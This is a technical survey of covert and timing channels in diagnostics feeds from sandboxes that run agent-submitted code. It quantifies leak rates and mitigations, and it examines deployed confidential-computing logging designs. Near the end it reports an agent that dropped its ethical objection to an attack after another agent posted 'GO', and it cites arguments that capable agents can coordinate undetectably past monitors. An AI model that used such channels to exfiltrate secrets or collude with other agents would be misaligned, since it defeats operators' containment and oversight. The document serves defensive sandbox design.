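Neither measure adds much overhead. Instruction-based scheduling adds no running time, though programs that use memory heavily get longer turns. With colouring, refilling the small caches takes at most 0.6 per cent of a program's turn on the DM3730. Colouring also leaves each program less cache, which hardly affects a program that needs less than half of the cache but can slow one that needs nearly all of it.

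Cock and colleagues chose not to add noise, because they calculated that reducing capacity by more than a factor of ten would take huge amounts of it. Hu's hundredfold reduction, which took 5 to 6 per cent of processor time, does not necessarily contradict this. Besides adding noise, fuzzy time gives the receiver a twentieth as many readings and disrupts synchronization. Hu's figure also comes from a single pair of programs.

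### Time protection

Ge and colleagues combined several kinds of partitioning in seL4 under the name "time protection", by analogy with the memory protection that stops programs from reading each other's data. The operating system

- gives each group of programs its own part of the shared caches
- clears the core's private caches and prediction tables when it switches between groups
- makes each switch take as long as the slowest possible one
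- gives each group its own copy of the kernel
- stops one group's hardware signals from interrupting another.

The third step is necessary because clearing a cache takes longer if a program has changed more of its contents. On an Arm processor, the switch time could itself carry 1.4 bits per turn until the team made it constant.

The fourth step, giving each program its own kernel, addresses a similar problem. When programs had separate caches but shared a kernel, one could still learn which kernel functions another had used, and this channel carried 395 bits per second on an x86 processor. With separate kernels, the measured leak was 0.6 thousandths of a bit per reading, which the team calls negligible because its tool cannot reliably resolve anything below one thousandth. But at one reading every two milliseconds, a thousandth of a bit per reading is half a bit per second, enough to leak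 a 128-bit key in a little over four minutes.

In tests of the hardware that programs share when they take turns on a core, time protection left no detectable channel on the Arm processor and one on the x86 processor. That channel ran through the L2 cache, where the information per reading fell from 2.7 bits to 0.05. The remaining leak came mainly from a feature that fetches data before a program asks for it, and the processor offers no practical way to clear that feature's memory. Turning the feature off reduced the leak to 0.006 bits, still slightly more than measurement noise would explain.

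With half of the cache available, benchmark programs ran 3.4 per cent slower on average on the x86 processor and 1.1 per cent slower on the Arm processor. The largest slowdowns were 11 per cent on the x86 and 7 per cent on the Arm.

Time protection does not cover the connections between processor cores and memory, because mainstream processors have no mechanism that divides their bandwidth strictly enough. Ge and colleagues therefore exclude covert channels between programs that run on different cores at the same time. That exclusion covers the memory-bus channel that carried 108 bits per second in Amazon's cloud.

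They accept this gap for public clouds because virtual machines there can usually communicate over the internet anyway. A diagnostics-only sandbox is supposed to have no such route, so the gap matters more there. The sandbox's operator could let only one group of programs run at a time, on one core or across all of them, but this loses much of the benefit of sharing the machine.

### Hardware support and proofs

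The problem with the x86 prefetching feature suggests that software needs hardware support to close timing channels. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) added an instruction, fence.t, to an open-source processor core. It compared clearing a list of known components with resetting everything in the core that a program's correct result does not depend on. The full reset worked best because it does not depend on identifying every component that might affect timing.

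At 1,000 switches per second, fence.t used 0.3 or 2.1 per cent of processor time, depending on the type of cache. It increased the core's area by 0.13 per cent. Trying to clear the same components with existing instructions was slower and left some channels open.

That core was simple and executed instructions in order. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, adapted the method to the OpenC910, a commercial core that reorders instructions for speed and has much more internal state to clear. They needed to add only one simple instruction, because the core could already clear its caches and prediction tables. In tests on three components, they measured large leaks before the change and none distinguishable from noise afterwards.

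Programs slowed by 1.0 per cent on average and by less than 1.6 per cent in every case. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022, because the tests assumed about 100 switches per second instead of 1,000. Both projects used programmable test chips, and neither covers channels between cores.

Testing cannot prove that no channel exists. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) sets out a way to prove this for seL4 with time protection. The proof depends on a model that tracks which memory addresses the system touches, and on hardware that meets stated requirements. It applies to a single core. Because the kernel had changed, some of seL4's existing proofs needed repair before they could be combined with the new one.

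### Which results apply to a diagnostics feed

Noise and delay work even on channels that nobody has listed. Fuzzy time slows any channel whose receiver needs a clock, and a timing mitigator bounds how much information the timing of an output can carry, whatever causes that timing. But, as with the noisy channels discussed earlier, these methods usually lower a channel's rate without reducing it to zero.

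Partitioning can reduce a covert channel's rate to zero, or to a level too low to detect, but only for the resources it separates. New hardware can add other shared resources, such as the compressed caches described earlier, so an operator has to repeat the work for each type of processor.

The Pump, predictive mitigation and fixed reply times are the most relevant to an agent that only reads a feed, because they control when an output appears. They suit completion events and job durations. StopWatch also applies, but only to the influence of neighbours. Fuzzy time partly applies, since a feed can also hold items back and deliver them in batches. None of these measures limits the information carried in the contents of an error code or a resource figure.

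Cache colouring and time protection apply to code that shares a machine, so they matter if agents can submit jobs that might exchange information inside it. They can also make a job's duration less dependent on its neighbours. But they do not affect the processor figure for the whole machine, which the feed reports directly, or a job that chooses its own error code. seL4's proof about storage channels does not help with the error code either, because the feed passes it on by design.

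The table gives rates in bits per second unless it states another unit.

| Measure | What it was applied to | Before | After | Cost | Relevant to an agent that only reads a feed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy time (1991) | Memory bus | Over 1,000 | Under 10 in one test; a general model predicts about 50 | 5–6% of processor time, slower replies | Partly |
| Probabilistic partitioning (1993) | Memory bus | Under 700 (calculated) | Falls with time in secure mode, to zero (calculated) | Less bus access for each processor | No |
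| The Pump (1993) | Timing of acknowledgements | At most 1/O (bound) | At most 1/(*n*O) (bound) | Almost none expected in honest use | Yes, for timing |
| Predictive mitigation (2010) | Timing of any output | No general figure | Any chosen limit (bound) | Delayed outputs | Yes, for timing |
| StopWatch (2013) | Neighbours' effect on timing | No figure | No figure | Heavy; three copies of the system | Yes, for neighbours' influence |
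| Fixed reply times (2014) | OpenSSL's replies | Nearly 100% correct guesses | 57% correct, with 50% expected by chance | 1.7% of processor time, lower peak throughput | Yes, for timing |
| Instruction-based scheduling (2014) | L2 cache | 1,400–2,400 | 0.1–400 | No added running time, but no other clocks allowed | No |
| Cache colouring (2014) | L2 cache | 1,400–2,400 | 1.7–76 | Up to 0.6% of a turn on one processor, less cache | No |
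| Time protection (2019) | Shared kernel, x86 | 395 | Below about 0.5 | 3.4% slower on average | No |
| fence.t (2022) | Private state of a simple core | Clear leaks | Most effective with a full reset | 0.3% or 2.1% of processor time | No |
| fence.t.s (2024) | Private state of a complex core | Clear leaks | None detected | 1.0% slower on average | No |

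## Designing the diagnostics feed to carry less

Delaying a feed limits what an agent can learn from timing but leaves the contents unchanged. The operator chooses those contents and can often reduce them more easily than the hardware's covert channels. Each cut also makes it harder for an honest agent to find out why its job failed, so it makes sense to start with the field that can carry the most information. In the imagined feed, removing the CPU figure and keeping the 200-character log line would lower the maximum information the two can carry together by less than 1 per cent.

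### Error codes in place of free text

If the sandbox replaces the log line with one code from a list of eight, each reading carries at most 3 bits instead of 1,314. With a reading every ten seconds, the maximum rate falls from 131 bits per second to 0.3. The job can no longer copy names or whole records into its error message. It can still control whether it fails and, to some extent, how, so even a short list leaves a storage channel.

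This works only if the sandbox chooses the code. On UNIX-like systems, a program picks its own return code from 256 values, so each code can carry eight bits. The operator can reduce these values to "succeeded" and "failed", leaving one bit. Messages with fixed wording should also leave out any file name that the job chose.

Doubling the number of codes adds only one bit to the maximum a reading can carry, so a list of 64 codes would have a ceiling of 0.6 bits per second, about 200 times lower than the log line's. An operator can therefore use fairly specific codes, as long as they describe the fault and not the data. A code for "date out of range" reveals something about the records to the agent even if the job was not written to leak anything.

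With codes alone, an agent may learn that its job failed on bad input, but not which line of the program failed or which record caused the failure. The agent can get much of this detail in other ways. The sandbox can return syntax errors in full if it checks the program before giving it access to the data. It can also return full traces from a trial run on dummy data. Someone with access to the real data may still have to read the trace for faults that only that data triggers.

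### Rounding the CPU figure and releasing it less often

Rounding the CPU figure to steps of 10 per cent leaves 11 possible values, from 0 to 100. Each reading then carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, instead of 13.3. If the feed also releases one reading every five minutes instead of every 15 seconds, the rate falls by a further factor of 20.

| CPU figure | Interval | Bits per reading | Ceiling in bits per second | Shortest time for a 128-bit key |
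|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 15 s | 13.3 | 0.89 | 2.5 minutes |
| Steps of 10% | 15 s | 3.46 | 0.23 | 9.5 minutes |
| Two decimals | 5 min | 13.3 | 0.044 | 50 minutes |
| Steps of 10% | 5 min | 3.46 | 0.012 | 3 hours 10 minutes |

The final figure, 0.012 bits per second, is a ceiling for one field, and every other field adds its own. The figure also assumes the agent gets only one reading every five minutes. If the feed instead saves 20 rounded readings and delivers them together, the agent gets them later, but the ceiling is still 0.23 bits per second.

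Rounding may limit a real sender less than the table suggests. A job that could reliably produce only 10 levels of processor use would lose little, since rounding leaves 11 values. Rounding still matters when readings are slow, because a five-minute average smooths out random activity and could make finer levels readable if the feed reported them.

Rounding also does not reliably hide small changes. If processor use is close to 45 per cent, a change of a fifth of a percentage point can move the reading from 40 to 50. The ceiling already allows for this, but an operator should not assume that rounding will remove a neighbour's small effect on the figure.

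Slow readings hurt debugging more than rounded ones do. A job that uses the whole processor for 20 seconds and then crashes would appear as 10 per cent in a rounded five-minute average, but an agent looking for an endless loop would still see a figure near 100.

Memory figures can stay useful even when heavily rounded. On a machine with 2³⁰ bytes of memory, rounding up to the next 1/16 of the total leaves 16 possible values, or four bits per reading. The two consecutive readings in E2B's sample data would then be identical. An agent could still see that a job was close to its memory limit, though it would notice a slow memory leak much later.

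### Releasing events at fixed times

Batching is more useful for events, whose timing can carry more information than their contents. If a job can finish at any millisecond within an hour, its completion time has 3.6 million possible values and can carry up to 21.8 bits. Reporting completions only every five minutes reduces this to 12 values, or 3.6 bits. The operator also has to remove or round the timestamps inside each batch, since an exact end time would reveal the timing that batching hides.

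A batch can also carry information in the number and order of its entries. Ten different entries can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so their order could add another 21.8 bits. Sorting the entries by a fixed rule removes those bits. Reporting only the latest status of each job, instead of every change since the last release, keeps the number of entries constant. In the imagined feed, one five-value status every five minutes can carry at most 0.008 bits per second, compared with 0.23 when the agent reads it every ten seconds.

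The main drawback is delay. If a job ends at a random moment, the agent waits two and a half minutes on average for the next release, so an agent that needs ten attempts to fix a program loses about 25 minutes. The agent also can't see the order of events within each interval, which can matter when one fault causes another.

### Padding to a constant size

A log may record a message's length even when it hides the contents, as OpenShell's does for messages on web connections. If lengths range from 1 to 4,096 bytes, each length can carry up to 12 bits. Padding every message to a multiple of 1,024 bytes leaves four possible lengths, which reduces the limit to two bits, and padding every message to 4,096 bytes reduces it to zero.

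Padding hides a message's length only from observers who can't tell the filler from the message, such as a person watching encrypted traffic or an agent that sees the padded size but not the text. An agent that can read the text can ignore the filler, so the operator has to restrict the text itself.

Debugging becomes only slightly harder if the chosen size fits nearly every message. If it does not, the sandbox has to cut off the longest messages, and the most useful line of a long error trace is often at the end.

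### Figures for one sandbox instead of the whole machine

Giving each agent an event count and a CPU figure for its own sandbox removes the direct routes between the two agents in the imagined matrix, but it does not reduce the maximum amount of information an agent's own job can send it.

The matrix entry for the neighbour's job becomes "changes indirectly" rather than a dash, because the two jobs still compete for the processor. This matters less when the operator has partitioned the machine well.

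An agent that sees only its own figures cannot tell whether its program is slow or the machine is busy, and may spend hours improving code that has nothing wrong with it. A "busy" or "not busy" indicator for the machine would help, but it would again let neighbours pass the agent up to one bit per reading.

### Withholding a field

Removing a field reduces its ceiling to zero if the field is missing from every run. The operator also has to check for other fields that reveal the same information, as with the full queue described earlier.

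Withholding a field hinders debugging more than any other choice, because the agent gets nothing in its place. It is easiest to justify for fields that rarely help anyone fix a program, such as host names and version numbers. If an operator still needs a field, the sandbox can send it to the operator alone, but the job can then use that field to pass information to whoever reads the operator's screen.

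### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Deployed systems already make some of these choices, though usually to keep data from staff or cloud providers, not from agents. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. Apple's engineers need to know whether the servers are working, but must not see users' data.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote shell, interactive debugging or general-purpose logging. Only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics" can leave a server, after several independent layers of review. Apple wanted to avoid two common accidents: a new software version starting to log sensitive data, and a network component recording thousands of requests while someone is troubleshooting. A list of approved fields keeps a new field inside until someone approves it, whereas a list of forbidden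 fields lets it out until someone notices.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers filter outgoing logs with a program whose source code Apple has published. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes this filter as protection against accidental disclosure. That is a reasonable goal for Apple because the servers run only code it has signed, so a deliberate sender would first have to get into Apple's own software. A sandbox that runs whatever an agent submits may contain a deliberate sender from the start, so it also needs to limit how much each approved field can carry.

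Outsiders can only partly check Apple's design. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note that Apple has not released all the source code and that researchers cannot reproduce its builds. In tests, they also found that the running service differed from its documentation. For example, the servers accepted some "one-time" access tokens more than once and apparently skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. These differences concern access to the service, not logging, but they are a reason not to treat a filter's published source as proof of what the running filter does.

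In 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Processors there can encrypt a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the host, but *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple does not rely on this alone, partly because of side channels. Apple treats every component, from the firmware to the application, as something it must trust and must make available for inspection.

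### AWS Nitro Enclaves

AWS's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that run alongside a customer's ordinary virtual machine, called the parent. The parent can open a read-only console showing an enclave's output, but only if the enclave was launched in debug mode (AWS, *nitro-cli console*).

Debug mode is hard to use on real data because it stops an enclave from proving what software it is running. An enclave normally proves this with a signed document containing measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its image, kernel and application. An outside service, such as one that holds decryption keys, can compare these with the expected values before it releases anything. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave in debug mode produces measurements made up entirely of zeros, which can't be used as proof. If the key service requires the correct measurements,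 an enclave with a readable console cannot get the key to the protected data.

This is a good way to separate debugging from real runs in a diagnostics-only sandbox. The agent could read everything while its program runs on dummy data, and the setting that opens the console would also keep the real data locked. But this protection works only if the key service's rules check the measurements. Otherwise, debug mode exposes both the console and the real data.

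Outside debug mode, the parent can still see the output of AWS's *nitro-cli describe-enclaves*, which includes an enclave's name, several identifiers and its number of virtual processors. These values appear to be fixed at launch, so code inside the enclave would have little to signal with, although a descriptive name could still disclose something. One identifier is the address of the enclave's socket, which carries ordinary data. An operator who wanted the parent to see only diagnostics would have to restrict that connection as well.

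### Log policies for confidential containers

Google's Confidential Space runs containers inside virtual machines designed to keep data secret even from the people operating them. Its logging rules divide control between the workload's author, who supplies the container, and the operator, who runs it.

The program's author can allow its standard output and error messages to leave the container always, never, or only on a debug version of the system. Google Cloud's *Launch policies* gives debug-only as the default. The operator has a separate switch, which is off by default on Google Cloud, and can send the output to a logging service, a console or both. Memory monitoring also runs only if the author allows it and the operator turns it on. Google Cloud tells users to switch from the debug version to the production version before they work on sensitive data.

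This arrangement works when the author is trusted and the operator should not see the data. In a sandbox for submitted code, the agent may be the author and could set its own policy to "always", leaving only the operator's switch to restrict the feed. The operator would have to set the author's policy itself or reject any container configured to output more than the feed allows.

The output switch is also all or nothing. "Always" lets out free text, with its full capacity to carry hidden data, while "never" removes even the basic facts an agent needs to fix a program. A short list of error codes would be a middle option, but the operator would have to build it separately.

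Debug versions also need watching. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed Confidential Space, warned that a workload on a debug version could reach a customer's AWS resources if the customer's access rules were missing a check.

### The four remaining channels in AgenticOS

AgenticOS, the proposed operating system for agents, restricts outputs more systematically than any of these products, but Zhao and colleagues expect four kinds of covert channel to remain. The table matches each kind of channel with the proposed mitigations and adds what each mitigation would leave in a diagnostics feed.

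| Channel | What the agent varies | Proposed mitigation | What would remain in a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The interval between calls | Group requests into fixed time windows | Which window an event falls in |
| Size | The length of a legitimate output | Send fixed-size blocks with random filler | The number of blocks |
| Presence | Whether it makes a call at all | General limits on rates and budgets | Whether a record reports an event |
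| Content selection | Its choice of wording or order | Fixed formats, lists of values or templates | The choice among permitted values |

Presence is the only channel that no mitigation specifically targets. Sending a record in every time window would hide an agent's silence from someone watching encrypted traffic, but someone reading the records could still detect it, because "nothing happened" is one more value a record can have.

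Zhao and colleagues expect rate limits, budgets and standardised outputs to reduce the remaining bandwidth until it is "difficult to exploit in practice", but they measured none of the four channels and give no rate. An operator adopting the design would have to count the values and intervals for each output, as with the CPU figure. They also accept that fixed time windows may increase delays and that each call may have more overhead than an ordinary system call.

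Even this design has a small diagnostics feed, through which agents can request a trusted time and their resource budget. The time gives them a clock. The budget could carry a signal between agents if one agent's activity can change the figure another sees, but the paper does not settle whether it can.

### The services that collect the diagnostics

Some program has to read the exact CPU figure before rounding it, and another may have to read the full error text before choosing a code. These collecting services handle everything the operator wants to withhold from the agent, so they are part of the sandbox's boundary. A fault in one can undo every reduction described above.

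Union.ai runs a platform for data and machine-learning jobs. In *Logging and audit*, it warns that any secrets, personal data or error traces in the output of a customer's code pass unmodified through the memory of the control plane, which manages the jobs. A later filter could keep this text out of an agent's feed, but only after it had passed through the control plane's memory.

In AgenticOS, the component that enforces policy also writes the audit log. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this component is more complex than the kernel below it, and suggest splitting it into isolated parts, such as one for files and another for web requests. The log stores digests, which are short fingerprints of inputs and outputs, instead of their text. A digest conceals a long document well, but if the value comes from a short list, a reader can identify it by calculating the digest of every entry and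 comparing them with the log.

Products in use have similar weak points. NCC Group advised Google to confine Confidential Space's workload launcher and other supporting services so that a flaw in one would do less damage. OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and cut standing privileges, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It is also expanding its security logging, which should help investigators but gives the services that collect the logs more to protect.

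A collector that serves several sandboxes is also a shared resource. Google Cloud warns that a large volume of logs on the serial console may slow the workload. If one job's heavy logging can also delay or displace another's entries, the two jobs have a channel through the collector, even though each agent reads only its own log. The collector therefore needs its own rows in the matrix. Giving each sandbox its own allowance of log storage and processing time would weaken or close this channel.

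The collector should round figures before it passes them to anything the agent can reach. Rounding them only on the dashboard does not help if the agent can query the exact values in the database behind it. Operators who need exact values for investigations can keep them in a separate store that no agent's credentials can open.

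## Deciding what remaining rate is acceptable and checking it

After reducing a feed's ceiling, an operator still has to decide whether the remaining rate is small enough. The best-known limits come from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense issued in 1985 and which Gligor's guide explains. The criteria's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds.

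| Rate | Guideline | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High"; secure systems should not have such channels | Many computer terminals ran at about this rate |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slow channels are often built deep into a system and cost a lot to reduce |
| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit the channel's use, wherever possible | Auditing can reveal a serious leak without slowing the system |

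None of these reasons depends on what the secret is. The comparison with terminals is also out of date, since the same reasoning would now put the "high" threshold at many millions of bits per second. A channel just slow enough to escape auditing can still carry 8,640 bits a day, enough for 67 encryption keys of 128 bits each.

By these thresholds, the 200-character log line in the imagined feed, at 131 bits per second, is a high-bandwidth channel. The CPU figure with two decimals, at 0.89 bits per second, is acceptable but should be audited. The rounded figure released every five minutes, at 0.012 bits per second, is acceptable without auditing.

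Current American guidance leaves the number to each organisation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, and CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the one on covert channels. It asks an organisation to identify possible storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional additions ask it to

- test some of the channels to find out which are exploitable
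- reduce their maximum bandwidth to values that the organisation sets
- measure some of them in the system's real operating environment.

NIST's standard selections of controls, including the one for high-impact systems, all leave out SC-31, the control for covert channel analysis. An organisation can therefore adopt the whole high-impact selection without looking for covert channels. NIST's guidance does call the analysis meaningful where information might cross between security domains without authorisation, which is the risk in a diagnostics-only sandbox. It also says developers are best placed to find such channels, so customers of a hosted sandbox have good reason to ask the vendor for an analysis.

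### A limit for short secrets

An operator could meet SC-31 by setting a maximum capacity, but Moskowitz and Kang object that capacity alone can mislead when the secret is short, as their zero-capacity channels showed. They propose adding a "small message criterion", which states what an operator will tolerate in terms of three values:

- *n*, the length of the message in bits
- τ, the time it takes to arrive
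- ρ, the percentage of it that arrives correctly.

For example, an operator might accept that a 10-bit message could leak in a week, but not in a second. Moskowitz and Kang want operators to use the criterion together with capacity and to tighten it for more sensitive data. They don't recommend specific values, and they leave the trade-off with performance to future work.

The value for accuracy needs particular care because a secret with errors may still be usable. If a thief receives a 128-bit key with 96 per cent accuracy, about five bits are wrong. There are about 265 million ways to choose which five to correct, and a computer can try them all quickly, so the errors hardly protect the key.

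Time is more useful to the defender, particularly if the secret expires. In an hour, the rounded CPU figure gives an agent 12 readings, which can carry at most 41 bits. If the operator replaces a 128-bit key every hour and no other field leaks it, a thief would still have to guess about 87 bits. That would take more than a million years at a trillion guesses per second. Limiting each job to an hour does not have the same effect if the key is never replaced, because the agent can submit several jobs and collect part of the key from each.

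*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems whose security breaks if a small, fixed amount of information leaks from those whose security fails only if information can leak continuously at a high enough rate. It also challenges the use of Shannon's capacity as the standard measure for covert channels.

### How long different secrets take to leak

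Dividing the size of a secret by the channel's rate gives the shortest time in which the secret could leak. The table assumes that the channel carries nothing else and transmits without errors.

| Bits per second | Example | 128-bit key | One megabyte | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | US threshold for "high" | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours | 2,500 years |
| 1 | US threshold for "acceptable" | 2 minutes | 3 months | 250,000 years |
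| 0.23 | Rounded CPU figure every 15 seconds | 9 minutes | 13 months | 1.1 million years |
| 0.1 | US threshold for auditing | 21 minutes | 2.5 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.012 | Rounded CPU figure every 5 minutes | 3 hours | About 20 years | About 20 million years |

A terabyte is a plausible size for the weights of a large AI model, the numbers it learned in training. Every rate in the table is low enough to protect the weights, but even the lowest is too high to protect a key that stays in use for a day.

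A database can be more exposed than its size suggests, because a thief may want only a small part of it. If the thief already has a list of 10,000 patients, one bit for each is enough to show who has a particular diagnosis. Leaking those 10,000 bits takes less than three hours at 1 bit per second and about ten days at 0.012 bits per second.

### Egress limits for model weights

Some AI developers already use the size of model weights as a defence. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure environments that hold its weights. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and experimental, and published no rate. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker already inside its systems would find it very hard to copy the weights out before being detected. Unusual bandwidth use would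 reveal the theft, and security systems could then block the traffic.

Anthropic says introducing the limits also forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It adds that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such a limit is attractive because nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre that lets only 10 gigabytes out, whatever method they use. A strict limit can also block text meant for paying users. But text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its models' answers can set a tighter limit. The paper suggests having the most capable models only answer questions within a fixed budget of bits, while a weaker model writes the full text for the user. The link between the two models would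 then resemble a diagnostics feed with a short list of codes.

A rate limit strict enough to protect model weights does almost nothing to protect short secrets. A limit of about 250,000 bits per second makes a terabyte of weights take a year to leak, but it lets a 128-bit key out in half a millisecond. The limit works only if someone notices the theft before it finishes, which is realistic over a year but not over half a millisecond.

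### When one bit is enough

Coordination between agents may need even less information than a key. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting leaked information does not necessarily limit the harm. Suppose a confined program holds a customer's financial records and can leak only one bit. An arbitrary bit of the records would probably do little damage, but a program that can reason about its receiver can use the bit for whichever fact matters most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. One bit is enough to convey this if both sides already understand which fact it refers to.

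One might reply that this is only compression, which capacity already takes into account. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the limit on information still holds. His objection is to the further assumption that a small leak does little harm, which he thinks is justified only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
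- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

A diagnostics-only sandbox for submitted code can easily fail all three conditions. The agent writes the sender, so it can choose the fact and agree on its meaning in advance. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and for a diagnosis shared by one patient in 100 the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A feed that reports only "succeeded" or "failed" can carry up to one bit per reading, so a single reading can be enough to reveal either fact. When the harm is spread across a lot of data, as with weights, the third condition is much easier to meet and ordinary limits on capacity still work.

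The argument is conceptual, but an incident at OpenAI gives it some support. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes an agent that had judged an attack "clearly unethical" but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These agents had already communicated a lot on a shared message board, and the short message drew on that context. Agents that could exchange only one bit would need some other source of shared plans, such as similar training or the same instructions.

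Slowing a feed to one reading every five minutes would still let a signal arrive within such a deadline. To prevent coordination, an operator would do better to remove figures that one agent can change and another can see. The operator can also restrict what the agents can do if they coordinate anyway, for example by requiring a person to approve consequential actions.

### Testing a channel against chance

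An operator who has calculated a ceiling also needs to test how much the remaining channel carries in practice. The tester runs many jobs with inputs chosen in advance, records what the feed shows for each, and estimates the mutual information between the inputs and the readings. The tester can look for a side channel by running an ordinary job on datasets that differ only in the secret, but looking for a covert channel requires a job that deliberately tries to affect the feed.

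The estimate will usually be above zero even without a channel, because a limited number of readings will match the inputs to some extent by chance. To measure this effect, the tester shuffles the readings many times, pairing them with inputs at random to destroy any real connection, and recalculates the mutual information after each shuffle. If the original estimate is higher than nearly all of the shuffled results, the channel is probably real. Ge and colleagues relied on a comparison of this kind when they tested seL4.

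For *k* possible inputs, *m* possible readings and N trials, luck adds roughly

(*k* − 1)(*m* − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

to the estimate, provided each value turns up fairly often. With two inputs, the 11 values of the rounded CPU figure and 100 trials, that is 0.07 bits per reading. With 10,000 trials, it is 0.0007 bits, so the test can detect a much weaker channel.

At one reading every five minutes, 10,000 trials would take 35 days. The tester can run several copies of the sandbox at once, but needs to make sure they don't disturb each other. Releasing the figure more often would also save time, but an average over 15 seconds behaves differently from one over five minutes.

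A slow feed needs a less sensitive test. A leak of a thousandth of a bit per reading would reveal a 128-bit key in about four minutes at the speed of the seL4 tests, but would take more than a year at one reading every five minutes.

A test covers only the inputs and readings that the tester tried. Cock and colleagues found a much faster channel just by changing what the receiver measured. A test can therefore confirm that a channel exists, but the ceiling is still needed when the result is no better than chance.

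### Detecting a channel in use

Auditing requires a way to tell a covert channel from normal activity. In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) looked for changes in the entropy of the delays between network packets. They used two measures because a channel can disturb either the distribution of the delays or their order.

Their entropy test sorts delays into 65,536 ranges, chosen so that normal traffic falls into each range equally often. A channel that makes some delays more common than usual lowers the entropy. The test doesn't measure the order of the delays, so it misses a sender that uses normal delays in an unusual order.

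The other test uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next delay is given the previous ones. In normal traffic, each delay depends partly on earlier ones, and a sender who chooses delays to fit a message tends to break this pattern. But in a small sample, most long sequences of delays occur only once, which makes the next delay look perfectly predictable. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore used a corrected version from research on heart and brain signals, which adds the ordinary entropy multiplied by the share of sequences that occur only once. This test sorts delays into only five ranges, so that sequences are more likely to repeat.

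They tried both tests, and two older ones, on three published channels. They ran each test on 100 samples of 2,000 packets, with a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal samples. The table shows the share of covert samples that each test detected.

| Test | Simple channel | Channel that copies the normal distribution | Channel that slightly alters existing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two distributions (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 100% | 2% | 1% |
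| Changes in variability over time | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The two entropy tests together caught all three channels, which no single test did. Using both could wrongly flag up to 2 per cent of normal samples, so a service that checked 10,000 samples a day might get up to 200 false alarms.

These tests could also apply to job finish times, but a diagnostics feed produces far fewer events than a network. With one event every five minutes, collecting 2,000 takes a week. In that time, the rounded CPU figure could carry about 6,900 bits, enough for 54 keys. Gianvecchio and Wang also used 10 million packets of normal traffic to set the ranges for each type of traffic, and a new sandbox has no such history. If the feed releases everything on a fixed schedule, its timing carries no information, and the operator has to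 test the contents instead.

Later work has dealt with some of these problems. *Real-Time Covert Timing Channel Detection in Networked Virtual Environments* argues that detectors which depend on past traffic and lengthy training do not suit clouds, where conditions change quickly. It proposes a real-time method based on wavelets, which analyse signals at several time scales. *Real-Time GPU-based Timing Channel Detection using Entropy* uses graphics processors to keep up with fast networks. Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby (2017), in *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, compared how ten published channels affect the features that detectors use.

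*CC-Hunter* proposes detecting covert channels inside the machine instead of in its network traffic. Inexpensive hardware would record conflicts over shared processor components, and software would estimate from their pattern how likely a covert channel is. This could help an operator detect jobs exchanging information on one machine, which watching the feed would not reveal.

Detection may become less reliable as agents improve. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents can, under strong assumptions about what they share, communicate in ways that a passive monitor has practically no chance of detecting. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nothing is leaking.

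### Accepting the channel or removing the secret

Moskowitz and Kang argue for accepting some leakage because they believe covert channels can never be totally eliminated from practical high-security systems. They say a designer has to improve security "without ending up with a secure brick".

In their payroll example, a low-security program asks a high-security one to pay staff for the hours they have worked, then resets the hours to zero. A reply from the high-security program would create a timing channel. One proposed design closes it by sending an empty reply at once, whether or not the request has arrived. The low-security program then cannot tell whether to try again, and may reset the hours of people who never got paid. The design keeps old versions of the hours to prevent this, but eventually has to delete them to free up space. Similarly, an agent whose sandbox returned nothing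 could not tell whether its job had failed or never started.

Keeping the secret out of the sandbox avoids this trade-off. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) argues that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause of the attempt. The software developer Willison (2026) describes how Deno Sandbox does this. Code inside the sandbox gets only a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real key when the code contacts an approved site. The code can still misuse the key through the proxy, but the feed cannot reveal it. For passwords and keys, this is better than any of the rate limits above because it works however fast the feed is.

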